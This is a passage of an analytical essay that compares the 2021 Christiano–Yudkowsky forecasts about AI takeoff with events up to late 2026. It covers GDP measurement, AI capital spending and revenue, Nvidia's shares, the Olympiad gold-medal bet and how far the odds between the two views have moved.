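Christiano offered Yudkowsky 10% growth as a marker in 2021, and four years of 19% growth would double world output. For even one year of 10% growth to go unmeasured, the missing output would have to be about 34 times the US AI industry's total sales in 2025. The missing output would also have to keep growing, because a fixed omission lowers the level of measured GDP once and does not affect the growth rate after that.

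The known measurement errors are too small to hide growth of 10% a year. Korinek and McKelvey's quality adjustment adds about half a percentage point to world growth on the continuous-price calculation. Official figures also leave out investment in reorganising firms, which the J-curve research tries to measure. This omission lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 points a year before 2018, and AI may have made it larger. Valuing in-house research at cost hides little growth because research budgets are small compared with the economy. If all these errors reached the top of their plausible ranges in the same year, true US growth might be 2 or 3 points above the official figure. That would be a historic acceleration for the United States, and economists could reasonably disagree about whether it had happened.

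Two checks make a much larger error unlikely. First, because every sale is income for somebody, the Bureau of Economic Analysis also estimates the economy's size by adding up wages, profits and other incomes. In the third quarter of 2026, this measure grew at an annual rate of 4.4%, almost the same as GDP. If buyers had paid for a large amount of output that statisticians failed to record as sales, the two growth rates would probably have differed more.

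The income measure uses the same price data as GDP, so it can't be used to detect errors in prices. Total spending, not adjusted for inflation, can. It grew at a rate of 6.2% in the quarter. If real output had grown at 10%, average prices would have fallen by about 3.5% a year (1.062/1.10 = 0.965). According to Brown, consumer prices in October were 3.8% higher than a year earlier. Statisticians could easily misjudge the price of an AI query, but to miss 10% growth they would also have to be wrong about rent, food and medical care.

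Some benefits of AI are outside the scope of GDP, so correcting prices would not capture them. GDP counts a free chatbot only through the cost of running it or the advertising that pays for it, however much its users value it. Those benefits could be large, but to match the output missing from GDP in a year of 10% growth, a billion users would each have to gain $8,500 more from AI than in the year before, which is more than most people in the world earn in a year.

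## The 2021 forecasts compared with events to 2026

World growth of about 3% fits Yudkowsky's prediction, but Christiano did not expect a boom by 2026 either. In 2021 they also made forecasts about spending, revenue, share prices and mathematics, and some of these are easier to check. Most had no date and described the world shortly before AI took over its own improvement, so many are still open.

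| Forecast | Position by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Christiano** | | |
| Google spends hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research | Its parent plans up to $205 billion of capital spending for all purposes | Open, moving his way |
| AI revenue is probably in the trillions | About $250 billion in the United States in 2025 | Open |
| Hardware and software make up 10–20% of GDP by the time AI drives its own progress | Probably several per cent | Open |
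| Coding assistants start below $10 million a year and then double yearly | One product alone passed $2.5 billion a year | Much too low |
| Nvidia falls relative to other AI-exposed companies | It rose much faster than most | Wrong |
| World output grows 10% in a year before the end | Forecast growth of 3.1% in 2026 | Open |
| **Yudkowsky** | | |
| Bureaucracy keeps AI spending from adding much to GDP | Little effect on world growth | Right so far, cause uncertain |
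| Trillions in AI spending and revenue are nearly prohibited | Four companies plan up to $740 billion of capital spending | Right so far, but under pressure |
| Jumps in income are likeliest in lightly regulated fields such as coding | Coding revenue jumped | Right |
| Computing production rising from 2.5% to 10% of world output would look like part of a takeoff | No such rise | Open |

### Spending, revenue and company values

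In their first night's exchange, Christiano told Yudkowsky what he meant by things getting crazy before takeoff. Google would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. Chip-makers would expand so fast that they bid up the price of their inputs, and companies would use their soaring valuations to fund research on a scale that mattered to the world economy. He guessed that the world was then spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and expected spending to reach something more like trillions.

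Google's parent, Alphabet, planned up to $205 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. That matches the forecast's order of magnitude, but the forecast has not yet come true because the money also pays for search, video and services for cloud customers. The higher memory chip prices that the IMF noted in October look like the start of the bidding he described.

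Revenue is further behind. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, added results for July to September. Revenue that quarter was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The original filing showed $16.3 billion for an earlier period, which Nolan (2026) described in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Growth had slowed by the third quarter, and the company had returned to an operating loss.

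Korinek and McKelvey estimated the whole US AI industry at about $250 billion in 2025. Christiano had thought technology companies could reach a few hundred billion dollars fairly smoothly, and they seem to have done so. Reaching the trillions he expected just before takeoff would require several more doublings.

Investors are already paying for that growth. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. When Christiano predicted speculative valuations, Yudkowsky asked whether he meant higher than those of Tesla or Bitcoin. Anthropic is now worth more than all Bitcoin was in 2021.

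Yudkowsky expected bureaucratic obstacles to prevent the spending Christiano imagined from producing much GDP. He then conceded that the spending itself could add hundreds of billions of dollars a year to world GDP. Both statements fit the data, since the increase in the four biggest spenders' budgets could add at most about a quarter of a percentage point to world growth in 2026, or roughly $300 billion. It is less clear that bureaucracy explains the small effect, because firms also need years to reorganise around AI.

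He also told Christiano that trillions in AI spending and revenue sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. The four companies' capital spending is rising about 1.8-fold in 2026, and another such rise would take it to $1.3 trillion in 2027.

In the later talks among Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky said that if spending on a single AGI project exceeded $50 billion, an outside observer should weakly start to suspect that Christiano was right. At $10 trillion, he thought the evidence might favour Christiano by a factor of 20. Christiano estimated that the whole effort to build transformative AI, including chips, data centres and research, would cost around $10 trillion. He considered $100 billion for training one model only slightly high.

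Four companies plan to spend an average of $185 billion each in a single year, so at least one has most likely passed $50 billion, even though data centres serve many purposes. By Yudkowsky's standard, this is evidence for Christiano's view. Spending has also risen fairly steadily. Christiano had said he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

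### The size of the industry when AI drives its own progress

Christiano forecast that the production of all hardware and software, plus research, would make up 10–20% of GDP when AI takes over the work of improving AI. That forecast could prove wrong fairly soon. METR's estimates imply that AI accounts for about 40% of the current pace of progress at Anthropic. Software is about 2% of US GDP, and the four companies' capital spending is about 0.6% of world output, so this broad industry is probably several per cent of GDP. If AI took over most of the remaining research within a year or two, the industry would probably still be below 10%.

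He added that visiting "alien accountants" would value these companies at 80% or more of GDP by then. He apparently meant their real worth, which no one can determine from company accounts.

Yudkowsky's marker is further off. Annual computing production would have to rise by about $9.5 trillion at today's prices to go from 2.5% to 10% of world output. The four companies' capital spending would take between four and five years to rise by that much if it kept growing 1.8-fold a year.

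### Coding assistants and Nvidia

OpenAI had released Codex a month before the 2021 conversations. Christiano predicted that its value would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. They discussed a bet that Christiano would win if income rose smoothly and Yudkowsky would win if it was "jumpier", but they never agreed on how to measure this.

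Christiano's projection, which doubles every year from $10 million in 2021, gives $320 million in 2026. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its coding agent, Claude Code, had reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion six months after its general release. In February 2026 the company put the rate above $2.5 billion, about eight times Christiano's projection.

This supports Yudkowsky's choice of coding as a likely area for a jump in income. Christiano's broader forecast of poor coding assistants followed by slightly better ones has also matched events. Total revenue for coding assistants probably rose more smoothly than revenue for a single new product, because a new product can take customers from older ones.

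Yudkowsky had also said that ten times as many programmers would not raise world GDP much, though he was less sure of this than of his other claims. So far, AI has made programming much more productive without any visible change in world GDP growth.

Christiano was clearly wrong about Nvidia. He predicted that its shares would fall relative to those of other AI-exposed companies, because he expected competitors to erode its large margin. He had lost a similar bet the year before, when his other semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia rose 70%.

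He suggested the Taiwanese chip-maker TSMC for comparison. Over the next two years, Nvidia's share price roughly doubled while TSMC's fell by about a quarter. By October 2025 investors valued Nvidia at $5 trillion, about nine times its value in September 2021. Nvidia's gross margin rose from about 65% of sales in the year to January 2022 to 75% three years later, according to its annual reports. This means its products sold on average for four times their direct cost, up from 2.9 times.

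The mistake is weak evidence about takeoff, because Yudkowsky made no counter-prediction and both men could have accepted that one supplier would keep its lead. When Shulman and Yudkowsky talked a week later, Shulman predicted that the use of AI chips would keep growing at enormous rates, but thought other producers might overtake Nvidia. Yudkowsky also found rapid growth in chip use plausible, even in a world that otherwise stayed "economically sad", so the boom in chips doesn't support one side over the other.

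### The Olympiad bet

Christiano had offered to bet Yudkowsky on almost anything, and in November 2021 they finally found a clear disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In this yearly contest, secondary-school students attempt six problems, each worth seven points, over two sessions of four and a half hours each.

Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would be capable of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano at first thought this was far out of reach. After looking up past problems and medal cut-offs, he raised his estimate to 8%, partly because solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough for gold. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025. He published these as their final numbers in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022.

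Yudkowsky summed up the early signs they had found: huge increases in GDP would support Christiano's view, and quick success at the Olympiad would support his own. He called this a pretty bare portfolio. Rapid growth requires useful AI to spread through the economy before takeoff, which only Christiano expected. A program that proves theorems needs no licence, customers or factories, so it can improve suddenly while the economy stays the same. Such an improvement would also suggest that AI's abilities are harder to predict than Christiano believed.

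Christiano and Yudkowsky never agreed on a bet about economic growth. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years before 2045 with real growth above 10% a year, caused by automation. Yudkowsky would win once there was clearly no time left for this, for example if growth went from under 10% one year to 50% the next. Christiano found these terms unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending.

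Yudkowsky had named two other events as more likely under Christiano's view: fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, and someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Christiano did not expect many such programmers, and thought spending of that size would come only after people had faced the danger from misaligned AI. He proposed betting on smaller versions, such as a $1 billion training run.

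An AI system from Google DeepMind reached silver-medal level at the International Math Olympiad in 2024. Shortly before the 2025 contest, the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* on the prediction site Manifold still gave only a 45% chance of gold. OpenAI then announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. Willison writes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that the model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind announced its own gold the following Monday, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. The market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano confirmed the result.

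Christiano's 4% forecast did better. Both systems solved five problems in 2025 but failed on problem six, which counted as the hardest under his rule. DeepMind's system solved problem six in 2024, but problem three counted as the hardest that year, and the system did not solve it.

### What the bet was worth

Christiano had agreed in advance that if an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit, meaning that the odds in favour of his judgement would double. Yudkowsky had given the event a probability of 16%, and Christiano 8%. Had no AI won gold, the odds would have moved toward Christiano by a factor of 92/84, or about 1.10, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. A reader objected that a doubling was far too much, given how little work either man had put into the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano accepted that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind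 much.

He had also written that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He thought a win would suggest that social factors and engineering effort limit takeoff more than slow, smooth progress in machine learning does.

But he said in advance that the bet would hardly test whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, or whether large investment comes before takeoff. Few people had invested in theorem proving, it had little economic value, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

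Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote in a comment on the Manifold market that he thought he had made a common mistake in his forecast by overestimating the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew. He also noted that Yudkowsky had picked the question on which they disagreed most. Christiano had raised his estimate within a week without seeing any new progress in AI, so he felt that this part of the error was not really about AI forecasting. He acknowledged that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

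That is a fair account, but he could not yet know how the gold would be won. His main worry had been that a fairly traditional theorem prover would get lucky in a year with suitable problems. OpenAI instead used a language model trained with general-purpose methods, which makes the result more surprising on his view. But large language models were the most heavily funded part of AI by 2025, so the advance came from where Christiano expected progress. It owed little to a neglected idea of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind.

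After OpenAI's announcement, one reader said they had lost track of which underlying models had produced the disagreement. The bet shows that Yudkowsky's estimate of AI's mathematical progress was better, but not whether AI will change the economy before a takeoff.

### Language models and breaks in trends

Yudkowsky told Shulman and Cotra that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, was noticeable evidence for Christiano's view, because that view had more narrowly predicted that larger models would work so well. But he said he would not be terribly surprised if GPT-4 improved on benchmarks without seeming much smarter in conversation. GPT-4 turned out to be much more capable, which was another modest success for Christiano.

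Shulman said that a huge kink in the loss graphs for automated programming or for problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view. The kink would have to come from a local discovery with much more impact than the transformer. Yudkowsky agreed that his view made such kinks much more likely, and increasingly so as the end approached.

The faster fall in the loss of OpenAI's models since February 2026 is something like this. It is only slight evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because the line became steeper without a sudden drop, and many small improvements, some found by AI, could produce the same graph.

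Yudkowsky also predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from first managing a narrow task to surpassing the best people at it. AI took one year to go from silver to gold at the Olympiad, whereas chess and Go programs took decades to go from strong amateur to champion. But Christiano had also expected mathematics and coding to take years instead of decades, so this result doesn't support one forecast over the other.

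### How little flat growth has settled

Flat growth is evidence for Yudkowsky's view only to the extent that it was less likely on Christiano's. Suppose the chance that world output would not grow by 10% in any year up to 2026 was 98% on Yudkowsky's view and 90% on Christiano's. Seeing no such year would then multiply the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. Someone who had given each view a 50% chance would now give Yudkowsky's 52%.

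| What happens | Chance on Yudkowsky's view | Chance on Christiano's view | Shift in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No year of 10% growth by 2026 | 98% | 90% | 1.09 toward Yudkowsky |
| A year of 10% growth by 2026 | 2% | 10% | 5 toward Christiano |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 16% | 8% | 2 toward Yudkowsky |

The percentages in the first two rows are illustrative, and 90% is probably too low for Christiano. He gave only a 25% chance of four fast years in a row before 2045, and on the first night he said his prediction would be wrong if AI transformed the world as early as 2025. If his view implied a 97% chance of flat growth, the shift would be 1.01.

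More years without a boom will be weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's unless Christiano's makes a boom likely in those years. If Christiano's view gives each coming year a 5% chance of being the first with 10% growth, and Yudkowsky's gives it 1%, each year without 10% growth multiplies the odds in favor of Yudkowsky's view by 0.99/0.95 = 1.04. Doubling the odds would then take about 17 years. If AI became so capable that the chances were 30% and 2%, each year without 10% growth would multiply the odds by 1.4, and they would roughly double in two years.

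Flat growth combined with very capable AI is therefore more informative than flat growth alone. In the talks with his colleagues, Christiano listed several things he thought would not happen before world output had doubled within a four-year period. They included a prototype factory that could build another factory in under two years, and an automated researcher that could, without human input, do the kind of machine-learning experiments people did in 2020. He also ruled out giant projects in which a company like Google automates itself without large effects on the outside economy.

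AI has already come close to the automated researcher. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the best model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. People still chose the tasks and supplied a clear measure of success, so the condition is arguably not fully met. Anthropic also uses AI to speed up its own research while world growth is still near 3%, which is a mild version of the self-automating company he ruled out.

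Christiano's forecast can still come true if the AI systems of 2026 start a four-year doubling of world output, but output would have to begin growing at about 19% a year almost immediately.
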